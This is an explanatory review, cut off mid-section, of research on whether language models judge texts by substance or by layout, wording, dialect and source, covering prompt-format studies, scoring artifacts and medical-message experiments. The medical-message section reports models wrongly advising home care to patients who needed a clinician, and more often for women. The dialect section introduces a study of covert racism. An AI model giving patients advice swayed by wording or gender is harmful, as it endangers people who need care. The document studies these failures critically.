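# Do language models judge a text by its substance or by its style, format and source?

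## What it means to judge a text by its substance

People now give web pages and scientific papers to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and ask which ones to believe. A model judges a text by its substance when its verdict depends on what the text claims and how well it supports those claims. The verdict might instead depend on the text's layout, spelling, length or publisher. Researchers have run experiments to find out which of these factors affect it.

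The idea is older than electronic computers. In *Difference Engine No. I*, a chapter of his memoirs, which the University of St Andrews dates to 1864 in London, Charles Babbage recalls that a member of each House of Parliament asked him about his mechanical calculator: "if you put into the machine wrong figures, will the right answers come out?" Babbage wrote that he could not understand the confusion behind the question, but he came close to answering it. He said that his later, more ambitious Analytical Engine could be built so that if someone stopped it and turned its wheels to wrong digits, it would still make the next calculation correctly. He thought this useless, since a proper engine would be locked under glass. The design would also protect only against tampering after the engine had received its question, and would not correct wrong figures in the question itself.

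The phrase appeared about a century later. Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) traces it to an article about army programmers in an Indiana newspaper, the *Hammond Times*, on 10 November 1957. One of the programmers, William D. Mellin, explained that the machine repeats the programmer's mistakes because "It can't think for itself." Mellin used "garbage" to mean a sloppy program. By 1961 a Virginia paper was applying the phrase to the information people fed into the machine, which is the usual sense today. Shapiro (2006), in *Antedatings in the Yale Book of Quotations*, also cites a use in a business journal from winter 1959.

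Many books credit someone else, an IBM instructor named George Fuechsel. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* traces how that claim spread. In August 2007 an anonymous editor wrote on Wikipedia that Fuechsel had originated the expression, and within a month another editor had marked the claim as needing a citation. Three years later a printed book repeated it, and in 2011 Wikipedia cited that book as the source. At least five books eventually told a similar story. Fuechsel himself had written in 2004 that he believed he had coined the phrase in 1958 or 1959, and then asked, "Did I?" He had not, because a newspaper had printed it in 1957. Nobody has shown that the books copied Wikipedia, but a reader who relied on footnotes would have grown steadily more confident in a false claim.

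Programmers also use a sardonic variant, "Garbage In, Gospel Out". The Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, explains it in the entry *GIGO* as a comment on people's excessive trust in computerized data. A model that summarises bad pages in fluent prose encourages the same trust.

### How a model turns text into an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, puts it formally, the model is a conditional probability distribution,

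p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

which gives the probability of each possible next token xᵢ after all the tokens before it. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The tokens that come before are the context. They include the user's question, any instructions from the developer, and any documents. Some products search for documents first and place what they find in the context, a procedure that engineers call retrieval. Nothing in the formula separates the facts in a document from its spelling. Both arrive as tokens, and both can change the probabilities.

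Language models learn to infer who wrote a text because this helps them a great deal in predicting what comes next. During training, a developer repeatedly adjusts the model to give more probability to the token that actually came next in an enormous collection of text. Andreas demonstrated the effect with a toy encyclopedia in which each article listed ten propositions and had one author. A third of the authors believed the propositions in a set A, a third believed a different set B, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. The articles carried no author labels. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of them, then tested it on new articles. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy.

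That is close to the best possible result. Suppose the two sets are equally large and do not overlap. An author who believes everything has a one-in-sixteen chance of drawing the first five propositions from a single set, and no reader could tell this author from one who believes only that set. Those cases make up about 2% of all articles. The network had therefore extracted nearly all the available information about authorship, though its only task was to predict the next proposition.

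In such a world a good prediction has two parts:

p(next | context) = Σ p(author | context) × p(next | author, context),

where the sum runs over the possible authors. The context first shifts the probabilities of the authors, and the authors then determine what is likely to follow. Andreas gives an example with the half-sentence "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it plausibly, a model needs the other beliefs of a person who thinks root vegetables have feelings. A correct statement about vegetables would be a poor prediction.

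Some writers are much more reliable than others, and *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that language models make use of this. Truthful writers tend to share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could learn this cluster of features, which the paper calls a persona, and use it to determine what kind of answer should follow. The team gave Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, questions that invite popular misconceptions. They then used a classifier to predict, from the model's internal state before it began to answer, whether the answer would be truthful. The classifier did better than chance, scoring about 65% on F1, a measure that balances misses against false alarms. Since only the question was available at that point, the classifier was probably detecting the question's style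 or its false presuppositions.

A second experiment is stronger evidence. The team trained Alpaca a little further on true answers to some of the questions, then tested it on unrelated ones. Truthful answers, as judged by an automatic grader, rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered them to 10%. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia produced no improvement, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain. The paper acknowledges that "no" is often the right answer in this test set, and a model could learn that without any notion of truth. Joshi and colleagues also leave open whether the features that mark the truthful cluster are only superficial.

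The researchers examined the mechanism in a very small model that they trained on arithmetic. Each equation began with a tag naming its "agent", and each operator had a true and a false meaning. Some agents mostly used the true meanings and others mostly the false ones. After training, classifiers could read both the true and the false result from the model's internal state, whichever agent the equation named. The researchers interpret this as the model computing both results and using the agent tag to select which one to output. If large models do anything similar, a model that gives a wrong answer may also have computed the right one, but selected the wrong one because of a signal about the writer. Whether large models do this is far from certain, because the toy model had only four layers and received the writer's identity as an explicit tag.

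Research suggests that source information also helps when training larger models. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) placed each document's web address before its text during training. After 60 billion tokens, the model's average score on nine tasks matched that of a model trained the ordinary way on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels brought no noticeable gain in that study, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) attributed this to the labels being too coarse and found that fine-grained quality scores also help.

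*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) offers two explanations for the effect of labelling training documents with their web addresses. The model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or the labels may help it organise the text without the model knowing which groups are good. The paper also found that short topic labels, which another model had written from the documents' contents, worked about as well as addresses, which supports the second explanation. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) provides more direct evidence that models learn which sources to trust. The researchers first trained a model on statements with one of two tags, which marked the source as reliable or unreliable. In a second round of training, the model absorbed new statements more fully when they carried the reliable tag.

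Sensitivity to style and source therefore comes from the training objective, before developers train the model to be a helpful assistant. Later stages can add other sensitivities. One such stage is preference training, in which a model learns to produce answers that people or other models rate highly.

### Substance, cues and the basic test

The substance of a text is what it claims and the evidence and reasoning it gives for those claims. A cue is any other feature, such as a heading, a spelling mistake, a confident tone or a publisher's name. Babbage's chapter describes a way of judging by a cue alone. He worried that an attendant might load the wrong digits into his printing apparatus, so he had the type for each digit notched along the side in its own pattern. A thin wire pushed down a row of type would then stop at any wrong digit. The wire could find errors without touching the printed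 face of the type because Babbage controlled the manufacture and made the notches match the digits.

Substance and presentation are not always easy to separate. A list of references is part of the evidence mainly for a reader who can look them up. Tone can also carry information, since a careful author uses "probably" to indicate how strong the evidence is.

To find out whether a cue matters, an experimenter makes a counterfactual edit. This means changing one feature of the text, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the model's answer changes. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, did this with statements such as "The capital of X is Y", to which they added the single word "Definitely". They measured the influence of a statement by how far it shifted the model's probabilities over possible answers a:

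Σ p(a | statement, question) × log [p(a | statement, question) / p(a | question)].

The score is zero if the statement changes nothing. If it moves a model from 50% "yes" to 80% "yes", the score is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. In the case that Du and colleagues report in most detail, "Definitely" raised the score for most yes-or-no questions but for few open ones. They suspect that the word makes "Yes" a likelier next token. That would still be an effect of wording on the answer, though a cruder one than being swayed by confidence. They tested small models from 2023, so the example is more useful for its method than for its numbers. The score also measures only the size of a shift, not whether the shift was justified.

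A change in a model's answer means little unless we know how much its answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Software usually picks the model's tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 60 of 100 runs. In another 100 runs with the same prompt, the count would typically differ by about seven through chance alone. If the experimenter then removes the headings from a document and gets 55, chance is enough to explain the drop. A drop to 35 would be very hard to explain by chance.

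Repeated runs do not reveal all the noise in an experiment, because almost any edit may change the output a little. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) had models answer contentious questions from pairs of conflicting web pages. As a baseline, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a page and compared the effects of their other edits with the effect of this harmless one. They also presented each pair in both orders, since order alone can change the answer. A harmless edit is especially useful when the model always picks the most probable token, because repeated runs then give nearly the same output even if the model is sensitive to trivial edits.

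The hardest part of testing this is keeping the substance constant. Rewriting a clumsy argument in professional prose may also make it clearer, and removing a page's references removes evidence as well as the scholarly look. Changing the line spacing doesn't affect the substance. The more an edit could change the meaning, the more carefully one has to consider whether a reader with good judgement would also have changed their answer.

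### When a cue is good evidence

People often rely on cues. Wan and colleagues summarise research in which readers check facts and scrutinise arguments, but also consider the source's credibility and their own prior beliefs. Much of this is sensible, because nobody can rerun the clinical trial behind every news report, and a publisher's record is evidence about whether its next claim is true.

An invented example shows how much the source should count. Claims of a certain kind are true 80% of the time in source A (odds of 4:1) and 50% of the time in source B (odds of 1:1). A reader checks one such claim, perhaps by redoing a calculation, and gets a result that is twenty times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Under the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the reader multiplies the original odds by 1:20. The odds become 4:20 for A (a probability of 1 in 6, or about 17%) and 1:20 for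 B (1 in 21, or about 5%).

The source still matters after the check. A claim from A remains more than three times as probable as the same claim from B, and a reader who gave both the same number would be throwing information away. But the check dominates. Both claims are now probably false, and the gap between them has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 12. (The logarithm of such a multiplier is the weight of evidence, and on that scale the check weighs a little more than twice as much as A's good record.)

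The same figures show what various mistakes would look like.

| How the reader handles the claim | Probability if from A | Probability if from B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives source and check their proper weight | 17% | 5% |
| Counts the source's record twice | 44% | 5% |
| Doubles the odds because the page looks tidy | 29% | 9% |
| Cannot carry out the check | 80% | 50% |

The answers in the last row, 80% and 50%, are right for a reader who cannot check, and ignoring the source would make them worse. The mistake is that the decisive evidence was available and had no effect on the answers. So an experiment in which a model's answer changes with the publisher's name does not by itself show an error. One also needs some idea of the publishers' records and of what other evidence the model had.

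A cue that used to work can become unreliable in two ways. First, a source's record is an average over claims of a certain kind, so a newspaper that is right about election results may be a poor guide to nutrition. Second, people can imitate the cue. Babbage's wire was trustworthy because nobody else was cutting the type, but a model often reads plain text, in which a liar can easily name a respected journal or adopt a calm professional tone. The 80% then no longer describes the texts that carry the cue, and any reader who keeps using it will be wrong more often than expected.

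### Four different failures

People who complain that a model "falls for style" may mean any of several faults, which need different tests and fixes.

The simplest fault is that an irrelevant cue changes the answer. If a model solves a problem when the options are labelled with letters but fails when they are labelled with numbers, the difference can't be justified, because the labels are not evidence about the answer. A counterfactual edit with a proper baseline is enough to detect this fault, because the effect should be zero.

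An informative cue should have some effect on a reader's judgment, and the error is to let it have too much. The reader in the table who arrives at 44% was right to favour source A but favoured it too much. To show this, an experimenter has to know, or build into the experiment, how reliable each source is and how strong the competing evidence is. Few real documents come with such numbers, so claims that a model "over-relies" on a source often rest on the researcher's own judgment of what would have been reasonable. That judgment may be sound, but readers should notice when a claim depends on it.

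Sometimes a model cannot assess the substance of a text. It may lack the knowledge to see that a dose is ten times too high, or the skill to follow a proof, so it relies on cues such as style and source. Researchers can test for this by introducing an error into the content while keeping the style and source the same. Editing only the cues will not reveal the problem. If the model gives the same answer after someone replaces the correct dose in a note with a wrong one, the dose did not affect its answer. Telling such a model to disregard presentation would do little good, since it has nothing better to use.

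The remaining failure is that bad text can make a model's own work worse, even when the model judges that text correctly. A model that learned to continue text in the manner of its likely author may continue careless text carelessly. For example, Alpaca's share of truthful answers fell from 39% to 10% after it was trained on falsehoods about unrelated subjects. To measure this damage, an experimenter has to give the model some other task, with and without the bad text, and grade the results, because asking for its opinion of the text would not measure it.

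## Prompt layout: the same question in different formats

The layout of a question carries almost no information, so changing a colon or a capital letter should not change a model's accuracy.

### FormatSpread

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built a tool called FormatSpread to measure how much a model's performance varies with the layout of the prompt. They used 53 tasks that required a model to choose from a fixed set of answers. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or five worked examples, and the question. The tool treats a layout as a combination of field names (such as "Passage" and "Answer"), the separator after each name, the spacing between fields, the capitalisation, and the numbering style of any list. It recombines these elements, so "Passage: …" may become "PASSAGE - …". The researchers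 never replaced a field name with a synonym, since that might change the meaning, and they kept the worked examples and their order fixed.

The spread is the gap between the best and the worst accuracy across formats. If a model scores 66% in one format, 61% in a second and 73% in a third, its spread is 73 − 61 = 12 points. Trying more formats can increase the spread but never reduce it, so a spread is hard to interpret unless we know how many formats the experimenter tried. Some of the spread is noise. Ten formats with the same true accuracy of 65%, each tested on its own sample of 1,000 questions, would typically show a spread of 4 or 5 points by chance. Sclar and colleagues used the same questions for every format, which should reduce this noise.

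With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest spread with LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, was 76 points. People usually cite this figure, though it comes from an extreme task rather than a typical one. In a later run in the same paper, with 320 formats, the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 had a median spread of 17 points and a maximum of 88. For GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, the median was 6 and the maximum 56.

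Small formatting edits could change accuracy dramatically. In one task the model had to sort short passages into four types of stereotype, and deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised its accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so the model must have strongly favoured wrong labels when the colons were there. There was no simple rule for finding a good layout. When the researchers made two small edits in a row, accuracy moved steadily in one direction about a third of the time, as expected if the three scores came in random order. A layout that worked well for one model also did not reliably suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points, switching to a different format put the other model ahead by at least 2 points in about 14% of cases.

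### A single character between examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 options, including a line break, a comma and a hash sign. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that ranges from history to mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B scored 52% with a line break and 34% with an ampersand. The spread across separators was 29 points for Gemma-2-9B and 16 points for Llama-3.1-70B, so the larger Llama model was not much steadier than the smaller one.

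The effect depended heavily on the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the spreads for the same open models were only 2 to 10 points. The largest MMLU spread, 46 points, came from GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. Much of that spread came from two separators. GPT-4o scored 33% with a question mark and 49% with a colon, but at least 61% with every other character. Few people would separate exam questions with a question mark, so the typical user would see a much smaller effect than 46 points. The paper recommends the line break and the exclamation mark, which worked well for the open models, but GPT-4o scored below its own average with both.

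A separator carries no information about the answer, but it helps a reader see where each example ends. Su and colleagues tested different separators in a task where the model had to look up an entry in a list. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The model's attention (the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens) to the correct entry was about 25% stronger with line breaks than with spaces. Line breaks were also by far the most common separator the team counted in a public training set. A model that has mostly seen items on separate lines may have trouble finding them when they run together.

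### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Both studies used software that scores answers by fixed rules. For multiple-choice questions, the software often checks which option letter the model gives the highest probability. If the model was about to write "The correct answer is B", most of its probability is on the word "The", and the ranking of the four letters within the small remainder may not match the answer it was going to give. For free text, the software may look for an exact pattern and reject "twelve" because the answer key has "12". A change of layout can therefore change how a model phrases a correct answer and cause the software to mark it wrong.

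Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the reported sensitivity. They gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 templates that differed in the wording of the instruction, the way of asking for an answer, and the labels on the options. They then compared rule-based scoring with scoring by a judge model, which saw the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response, and decided whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

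On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under rule-based scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Model rankings also became more stable. For the four open models, the average correlation between the rankings under any two templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. On a set of mathematics problems, software that could recognise equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the judge's. So the instability comes from rigid rules rather than from automatic scoring in general.

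A judge model can itself respond to the formatting of an answer, but this one had the correct answer to compare against, and human graders largely agreed with it. The human graders checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues treat this as a high rate of agreement, but whether the models got the other 27% right depended on the template. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, that share was 48%. The models always picked their most probable token, so random sampling doesn't explain these changes.

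A stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right under one template and 90 under another. The spread in accuracy is zero, but the ten mistakes may be entirely different, in which case 20 of the 100 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Someone comparing two models on a benchmark can ignore this, but it matters to someone who asks a single question once.

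The objection weakens the older results but does not refute them. When Sclar and colleagues compared two scoring methods, a single small edit changed accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases if the software matched the beginning of the answer, but in only 11% if it ranked the options by probability. Su and colleagues scored their open models by probability and GPT-4o by a search pattern, after their first pattern had failed to parse GPT-4o's answers correctly. Gemma-2-9B averaged 61% on ARC-Challenge in their experiment, against 90% in Hua and colleagues' experiment, which used a judge. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but a gap of that size suggests that probability scoring missed much of what the model could do. However, Hua and colleagues did not test the 2023 models or vary the separator between examples, so their result does not show how much of either effect would remain with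 better scoring.

### Prompts that have nothing to do with the task

FormatSpread took its layouts from a fixed set of rules. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) instead searched for instructions that have no apparent connection to the task but still improve a model's score. One model wrote 24 candidate instructions built around a persona, a ritual or a tone of voice. A filter removed any that contained words related to the task, such as "equation" for mathematics. The researchers tested the rest on training questions, had the same model write variations on the five best, and repeated this three times. They then tested the winning instruction on questions not used in the search.

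Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the four models, averaged 73% across seven benchmarks with these irrelevant prompts. It reached 60% with the best general-purpose prompting method and 68% with PromptWizard, a program that tunes a prompt for each task. Using one irrelevant prompt for all seven benchmarks worked as well as using a separate one for each. On the smallest model, however, the standard request to think step by step did slightly better than the irrelevant prompts, and on the other two models the irrelevant prompts roughly tied with the best alternative.

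On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen3.5-27B scored between 47% and 83% with the general methods and 92% with an irrelevant prompt. It is hard to say what this shows about the model's reasoning. The low scores are surprising for a model of this size and date. The irrelevant prompts also had to tell the model to answer the question directly, which is useful for any task. Some of the gain may have come from answers that were complete and easy for the software to read, in which case the prompt changed how the model presented its work more than how well it reasoned.

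The same search found prompts that made models favour the first option on a multiple-choice test, often more strongly than a plain command to pick the first answer did. These prompts were about being first, so they were somewhat relevant, but they never mentioned the options.

### Layout in newer models

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a single-author preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, provides the clearest evidence about recent models. Eliav generated a fictional reference work with thousands of invented star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could have learned the facts in training. He presented the same facts as plain lines, flowing prose, a table, and markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points, and asked models for particular details.

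In contexts of up to about 64,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, the format made almost no difference. Every model answered 98% to 100% of the questions correctly in every format. Differences appeared in longer contexts.

| Model and nominal context length | Markdown | Plain lines | Prose | Table | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 82% | 38% | 87% | 87% | 48 points |
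| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 95% | 85% | 97% | 93% | 12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 67% | 87% | 67% | 82% | 20 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 256,000 tokens | 90% | 95% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 tokens | 100% | 93% | 97% | 95% | 7 points |

Claude Haiku 4.5's drop in accuracy on plain lines is too large to dismiss as noise. The smaller differences are less certain, because each percentage comes from only 20 questions asked three times. If each question got the same result all three times, the 20-point gap for Claude Sonnet 5 would amount to four questions, which could be chance. About three quarters of that model's wrong answers in markdown at the longest setting were refusals on the grounds of too little information. The table also takes 37% more tokens than the plain lines, so a model may do better on plain lines partly because the prompt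 is shorter. Length cannot explain Haiku's result, because it did worst on the shortest format.

A second experiment gave the models between 10 and 160 rules to follow while writing a short essay. The number of rules mattered far more than their layout. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, in 24% with 40, and in none with 80. This decline occurred in every format. The share of rules that a model obeyed never differed by more than about 5 points between markdown and plain text. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception for other layouts. With 40 rules, the share it obeyed was 18 points lower when the rules were written as prose instead of plain lines. In such cases, its replies often contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like internal rule-checking.

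Models can also miss a cue that people would take from the layout. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) tested 20 models on requests to edit a pasted text. On the line after the pasted text, the user made a casual remark, such as a complaint about a bad night's sleep. GPT-5.6 Sol worked the remark into the edited text in 32% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 29% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 19%. Explicit markers around the pasted text cut these rates to 12%, 3% and 2%. An extra blank line, which many people use to signal a change of subject, didn't significantly reduce the error in any model, including these three, which are much more capable than the models of 2023.

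### Telling the model what the layout means

An added instruction can fix some of these problems. When Panthi and colleagues kept the markers and told the models to leave out any text beyond them, the error disappeared in all three frontier models but persisted in a few small ones, at rates of up to 12%.

Su and colleagues tried a similar remedy, adding a line that named the separator. Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU rose from 50% to 64%, and the two Llama models gained about 3 points each. The paper describes these gains as greater robustness, but a higher average doesn't imply a smaller spread. In the full results, Qwen's spread fell from more than 23 points to about 16, while the spread for the two Llama models hardly changed.

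The order and labels of multiple-choice options need a different correction, because a model may favour a label whatever the question is. Hua and colleagues mention a case where changing the labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge. One remedy is to measure the model's preference with an empty question, such as "N/A", and then correct for it. Suppose the model assigns 60% to A and 40% to B on the empty question, and 55% to A and 45% to B on a real one. Dividing each real figure by the matching figure from the empty question gives 0.92 for A and 1.13 for B, so the corrected answer is B. Another method estimates the preference by showing the model a few questions with their options in different orders. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) points out that such corrections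 leave the model itself unchanged, so users have to repeat the work for each new task.

### Training models to ignore phrasing

A model should be steady when only the phrasing changes, but it must still respond when the question changes. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, measure both at once. They create rewordings by translating a request through several languages and back into English, then divide the variation in the model's responses into three shares:

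1 = share from intent + share from phrasing + share left over.

The leftover share is the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. If the shares were 0.7 for intent, 0.1 for phrasing and 0.2 left over, most of the variation would come from what people wanted and little from how they put it. Among five Llama and Gemma models, the larger ones usually had a higher intent share, but the gains were uneven and often modest. The larger models also tended to be more sensitive to phrasing. Both shares could be higher because less of the variation was left over. The measure doesn't measure correctness, since a model could give the same wrong answer to every rewording.

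In a thesis, Sadrieh tried to reduce this sensitivity by training four models from two families. Sadrieh first found that a single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every question. On average, 54% of the variation in performance on individual questions came from the particular combination of phrasing and question, so a user can't solve the problem by finding one good template. This fits the human check by Hua and colleagues, where the average stayed stable even though many individual results changed.

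The obvious remedy is to train a model on several phrasings of each instruction. Each phrasing produces a gradient, which specifies an adjustment to each of the model's parameters. Sadrieh found that for 57% of parameters, at least two phrasings produced adjustments in opposite directions. Averaging the adjustments, as ordinary training does, cancelled about a fifth of their total size.

The thesis introduces two methods that resolve these conflicts before each update. Prompt-TIES discards very small adjustments, finds the direction with the most support, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If three phrasings produce adjustments of +0.6, +0.5 and −0.2 for a parameter, an ordinary average gives +0.3, while Prompt-TIES gives +0.55. Prompt-DARE discards adjustments at random instead of by size, enlarges the rest to compensate, and then continues in the same way. When training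 updated all of a model's parameters, the two methods nearly halved the variation on individual questions with little loss of overall accuracy.

Training on more phrasings raised accuracy the most but did not reliably reduce that variation. Two more elaborate methods, which penalise a model for representing or answering rewordings differently, did not reliably reduce it either. Their benefits did not carry over from the training material to the test material.

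Su and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama model on data with randomly varied separators, and report that this did not help. But after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, the model's MMLU scores varied by only about 1 point across the 30 separators, so there was almost no sensitivity for the random separators to remove.

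## Patient messages and dialect: the same content from a different writer

Spelling, hesitation and dialect give a reader information about the writer that a colon does not. Language models learn in training to infer who wrote a text, so these features might lead a model to treat two people differently even when they say the same thing.

### Patient messages with the same symptoms

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested this with about 200 medical cases. Some were GPT-4-written summaries of cancer patients, each paired with a patient's question. The others were health questions posted on Reddit. The researchers left out conditions that depend on sex, such as ovarian and prostate cancer.

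Each case had nine edited versions. Simple rules produced five of them by putting the text in capitals, putting it in lower case, turning full stops into exclamation marks, inserting or replacing letters at 3% of positions, or adding spaces and line breaks at 1.5% of positions. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, produced the other four by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, or rewriting the message in hesitant or in colourful language.

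In one case, a 51-year-old woman who began immunotherapy for melanoma a month ago asks about a rash. The hesitant version of her message adds only hedges to the original. It begins "I think I've developed a rash on my arms and legs". She asks whether it is "perhaps" a side effect, or whether she should "maybe" be concerned about something else, and ends with "I'm not sure." The colourful version opens with "Oh god", and the one with typing errors contains "feWw days".

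GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med each answered every message three times. Llama-3-8B then extracted three yes-or-no decisions from each answer: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should visit a clinician, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource. Decisions also change when a model answers the same message twice, so the researchers measured that rate and subtracted it. The table gives the home-care results in percentage points above the rate for repeated answers.

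| Edit | All changes | Changes towards home care | Wrong changes towards home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
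| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

A change counts as wrong if clinicians judged that the patient needed more care. The researchers had clinicians' judgments for only 60% to 80% of the cases, so a figure in the last column can exceed the one beside it. The other two decisions changed less, with 2 or 3 extra changes per 100 on average.

Extra spaces and capitals carry little information about a patient, so they are a useful comparison for the other edits. They still changed an extra 5 or 6 decisions in 100. Much of the effect of the edits therefore has little to do with who seems to be writing, and resembles the sensitivity to layout in the previous section. Colourful wording had roughly twice the effect, and its margin of error does not overlap with that of capitals. Hesitant wording may also have had an effect of its own, but its margin of error overlaps with that of capitals.

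The paper emphasises changes towards less care, since these are the most dangerous. However, typing errors produced 7 extra changes per 100 and only 1 of them was towards home care, so most of the others must have been towards more care. The same is true of hesitant wording. The paper also reports that overall accuracy did not change, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would not notice that some patients who needed a doctor were being told to stay at home.

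Most edits changed the models' advice about visits, and made them wrongly stop recommending one, more often for women than for men. With extra spaces, the models' error rate was about 7 points higher for women. However, the men and women in the data had different complaints, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one that changes only the patient's gender.

Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed the gender markers and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed. No model guessed correctly more than 60% of the time, so the groups may differ mainly in the kinds of illness a model associates with men or women. In the cancer data, GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the patients it guessed were women.

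A further experiment asked models to diagnose patients from 1,333 case descriptions, mostly taken from medical exam questions. Each of seven edits lowered accuracy by about 7 points. The drop was nearly the same when the models read a plain case description (7.5 points) as when they questioned a simulated patient over several turns (7.6 points). These figures don't support Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that conversation makes the problem worse.

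The researchers also ran the models with random sampling turned off and report that 24% of decisions changed. Their table for that run also gives 24% for the unedited messages, which should have been zero, so the figure is hard to interpret. All four models are old, and the results may not hold for current ones.

### Medical students and the same kinds of edits

If doctors also changed their advice when a patient wrote differently, the models would only be copying normal practice. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) examined this in *The MedPerturb Dataset* with 36 medical students, who read edited and unedited cases and made the same three decisions. No student saw two versions of the same case. The study used nearly the same four models as before.

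The paper concludes that edits to gender and style affected the students less than the models. Its evidence is a measure called mutual information, which indicates how well one can predict the decision on the edited case from the decision on the original:

Σ P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

where a is the decision on the original, b is the decision on the edited version, and the sum runs over all combinations of yes and no. The paper treats a higher score as greater stability.

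This is a poor way to compare the two groups, because the models almost never recommended home care and the students recommended it much more often. Suppose a student recommends home care in half of all cases, a model recommends it in 2%, and neither ever changes a decision after an edit. With natural logarithms, the student scores 0.69 and the model only 0.10, so the model looks much worse even though both are perfectly stable. This result therefore doesn't establish that the students were steadier, though they may well have been.

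The edits in this study were also less careful. Hesitant wording lengthened the average cancer case from 108 words to 168, compared with 115 to 122 in the earlier experiment. One patient on chemotherapy writes that she almost passed out when she got up from bed. In the hesitant version, she adds that it could be nothing and suggests low blood pressure as a cause. In the colourful version, she asks whether she should be heading to the emergency room. A doctor could reasonably respond to these additions, so the clinical content was not constant.

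Another edit, in which GPT-4 interviewed a simulated patient and summarised the replies, affected the students far more than the models. With these summaries, the students recommended home care over 30% more often and tests or other resources 20% less often, while the models' average advice hardly changed. The summaries may have left out important facts. One omits the patient's age and adds that he has no known allergies, which the original never mentioned. The models' stability is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that gives nearly every patient the same advice will tend to repeat it after an edit.

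### The same tweet in two dialects

Sociolinguists have long studied attitudes to dialect with the matched-guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' characters. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the technique for language models, using 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

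The researchers placed each tweet in a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured how probable various adjectives were as the next word. If "lazy" is more probable after the African American version than after the translation, the model associates the dialect with laziness. The prompts never mentioned race. The team tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

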